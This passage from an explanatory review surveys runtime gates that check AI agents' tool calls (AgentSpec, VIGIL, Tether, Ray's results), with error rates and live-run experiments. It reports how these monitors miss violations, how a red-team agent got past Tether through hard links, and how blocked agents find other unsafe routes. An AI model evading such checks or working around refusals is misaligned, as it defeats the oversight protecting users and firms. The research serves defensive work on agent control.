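- A total that has passed €2,000 never comes back down. In whole euros, the algorithm therefore needs to distinguish only the totals from 0 to 2,000 and "more than 2,000", which makes 2,002 cases.
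- If a run breaks the cap for one recipient, the payments to that recipient break it on their own. The algorithm can therefore check a single recipient, even if the assistant pays thousands.

A rule that payments must never outnumber approvals doesn't meet these conditions, because it compares two counters. The difference between two rising counters can go up and down, so comparisons like this can make the problem undecidable again. A gate can easily enforce this particular rule, but Ray's PSPACE result doesn't cover it.

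### Why a list of allowed actions is not enough

The simplest gates have a fixed list of allowed actions and no memory. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) gives a small example in which any such list fails. An agent investigating a failed software release may select an unreviewed version, record a review, and route live traffic to the selected version, but it must not route live traffic to an unreviewed version.

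In the safe run, the agent selects the unreviewed version, records a review and routes the traffic. In the unsafe run, it leaves out the review. Each action is acceptable in some context, so all of them are on the list. When the agent proposes to route the traffic, the gate receives the same action in both runs and must make the same decision, so it either allows the violation or blocks the safe run. R1 has the same structure because whether a payment is acceptable depends on an earlier approval.

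A monitor can solve this example by tracking whether the agent has recorded a review. Zhu and Wang's system also checks changes to the agent's plan. In the unsafe run, the agent replaces its goal with "production responds" and drops the review, and the system rejects the new plan before the agent can route any traffic. In tests on 48 unsafe cases and 48 matching safe ones, the system prevented every forbidden outcome and completed every safe task. However, the cases came from a small model in which the effects of every action were known, and someone the firm trusts must first approve a structured description of the task.

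The tests also show that a history of actions may not contain enough information to prevent a violation. A comparison monitor that tracked the permitted sequences of actions failed to stop the violation in 11 cases. Those violations depended on other details, such as which resources an action affected or whether the agent's information was out of date.

### Rules over histories in AgentSpec and VIGIL

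*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for writing rules that a gate can enforce. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions and a response. For example, when an agent starts a financial transaction, a rule might check whether the amount is above a limit and, if so, ask the user to confirm the transaction. The system works with agents that run code, household robots and self-driving cars. In Ray's classification, it is a gate whose guarantee depends on the conditions in its rules being evaluated correctly.

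Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *VIGIL* that AgentSpec can't check for some violations because it evaluates a rule only when the triggering action comes up, without access to details such as which earlier step produced a file. Their system, VIGIL, keeps the whole history as a list of events with named arguments. Its rules can require one event to come before another and both to involve the same object. A rule for R1 could therefore require that the same payment was approved earlier.

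At each step, VIGIL passes the history and the rules to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If the proposed action would break a rule, VIGIL blocks it and identifies the event responsible. If a rule requires something to happen later, as R3 does, VIGIL checks it only when the run ends. By then it can report a missing confirmation but can't prevent the payment.

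The solver's answer is exact for the history and rules it receives, but both can be wrong. The history contains only tool calls, not what happens inside a script. In one run, a script created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between, and VIGIL missed the violation. A language model translates the rules from ordinary English into VIGIL's language. Software checks that a translated rule refers to things that occur in the run, but not that it means the same as the original. In one case, the model translated a rule about *bulk* changes to a calendar into a rule about all changes, and VIGIL raised an alarm when the agent moved a single appointment.

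Li and colleagues compared several systems on 72 runs that broke a rule and 80 that didn't. Many of the violations depended on earlier events.

| System | Violating runs caught (of 72) | Compliant runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge of the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which checks each call against permissions | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

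On AgentDojo, where a single call is usually enough to identify a violation, AgentSpec caught 96.7% of violating runs and VIGIL caught 99.3%. How much a full history helps therefore depends on the kind of rule the firm wants to enforce.

VIGIL took an average of 4.4 seconds per run, including 4.1 seconds to translate the rules and 0.3 seconds to run the solver. A firm that stored its translated rules could avoid most of the delay.

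### Following data through Tether

A gate that checks only tool calls can miss what a script does. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) addresses this by running each command in a temporary copy of the file system and recording its requests to the operating system. It translates these requests into a few general actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the policy. It holds outgoing network requests until it has decided whether to forward them. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether applies the changes to the real files; otherwise, it discards them.

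For local files, this is much like an edit automaton, because changes to them can wait until the run ends. Network requests can't wait that long, and Sistla and colleagues state that Tether can enforce only safety properties.

Tether labels each file by sensitivity, and the label follows the data. In the paper's main example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy has made the report sensitive. Sending the inventory through several temporary files doesn't get around the block, since each copy passes on the label.

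#### What is proved and what is assumed

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean 4, a system for writing proofs that a computer can check. They proved, for example, that adding a permissive rule can't override another rule's refusal, and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. For the policy in their tests, they also proved seven guarantees that hold for action sequences of any length. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start.

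These proofs apply to the general actions, not to the commands themselves, so they assume that Tether's translation never leaves out a relevant action. If the translation missed one of the many ways to copy a file, the copy would keep a harmless label and the agent could upload it. To reduce this risk, the translation overestimates data flow. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that the script copied data from the first to the second.

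The researchers tested the translation with randomly generated chains of file operations whose correct labels they knew. They also asked an agent to get past Tether in ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds for each. The agent's success rate was 40% against an early version, which overlooked hard links (second names for the same file), and 0% after two sets of repairs. These results make the assumption more plausible but don't prove it.

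#### Results on recorded runs

On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Most of the 74 contained changes to protected files that the task hadn't asked for. In 17 of the 74, a command such as a search through all files had opened a secret file. In the same study, Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, caught 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs with Claude Sonnet 5. When given Tether's policy, it caught fewer attacks (89.2%) but also blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%).

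The perfect score leaves out runs with actions that Tether doesn't model, including background processes and database queries. Tether can block these actions completely, but it can't yet follow data through them. It also can't recognise an attack that depends on meaning, such as malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues refined their policy by evaluating it on runs from the same benchmarks, so it may do worse on new tasks. They report that recording the system requests slowed their experiments significantly, but don't say by how much.

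### How blocking changes what the agent does

Most of these results come from recorded runs, in which the agent can't react to a refusal. A live agent may give up, ask for approval or look for another way to do the same thing. So a judge's error rates on recorded actions may not predict how well a gate works.

Ray proves this with two systems that behave identically without a gate. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two assistants each propose two actions per run. The first action breaks a rule 20% of the time, and the judge can't detect when it does. If the gate allows the first action, the second never breaks a rule. If the gate blocks the first action, assistant A's second action still never breaks a rule, but assistant B's does 30% of the time.

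To prevent every violation, a gate must block the first action of both assistants. It can then allow A's second action, so it blocks an average of 0.8 compliant actions per run with A. It must also block B's second action, which raises the average to 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 with B. Logs from runs without a gate are the same for both assistants, so this difference can't be found by analyzing them.

#### A gate that remembers the first refusal

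A gate may also need to remember the judge's score for an action the gate has already blocked. Ray calculates this for a small model in which the agent gets a second try only if the gate blocks the first. The judge gives the first proposal a high score in 40% of runs, and 80% of these proposals are violations. It gives a low score in the other 60% of runs, and 20% of those proposals are violations. The second proposal gets the same score in every run, but it is a violation 60% of the time after a high first score and only 2% of the time after a low one.

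A gate is allowed to let a violation through in at most 5% of runs. The table shows how many compliant proposals the best gate of each kind has to block to stay within that limit.

| What the gate uses | Compliant proposals blocked per run |
|---|---|
| Both scores | 0.55 |
| The current score and whether this is the second try | 0.86 |
| The current score only | 1.14 |

The best gate blocks both proposals after a high first score. After a low first score, it allows the first proposal in about 35% of runs and only the second in the rest. A gate that doesn't retain the first score can't do this, because it can't distinguish between second proposals.

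#### Live runs with and without a gate

Ray also ran an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model on AgentDojo, without a gate and with each of two gates. One gate used a judge with 3 billion parameters and the other used a judge with 7 billion, but their thresholds also differed, so the results don't show which judge is better.

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
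|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion judge | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion judge | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped most attacks, but only by blocking more than three quarters of all tool calls. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate reduced the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The other gate's reduction in attacks was not statistically significant.

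Good results on recorded instructions didn't carry over to live use either. Gemma-2-9B was one of the better judges in the fifth section's comparison, but when it was used as a live gate in the banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls and reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144. That difference could easily be chance.

In a further experiment, Ray repeated 389 attack attempts with and without each gate. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the other gate, the counts were 29 and 22 attacks, respectively. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking leads the agent into new attacks.

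That conclusion is too strong, because the agent's behaviour also varies by chance. Without a gate, 45 of these 389 attacks succeeded in the first experiment and 38 in the second, with the same settings. Some of the attacks that succeeded only with a gate may therefore have done so by chance. Repeating the runs without a gate and comparing each result with its counterpart in the first set would show how many such differences to expect by chance.

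Dantas and colleagues describe stronger evidence that agents work around refusals. In a study on τ-bench, a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the result may differ for other agents. To find out how a gate affects its own assistant, a firm would have to run the assistant with the gate on and count the violations that still get through and the tasks customers can no longer complete.
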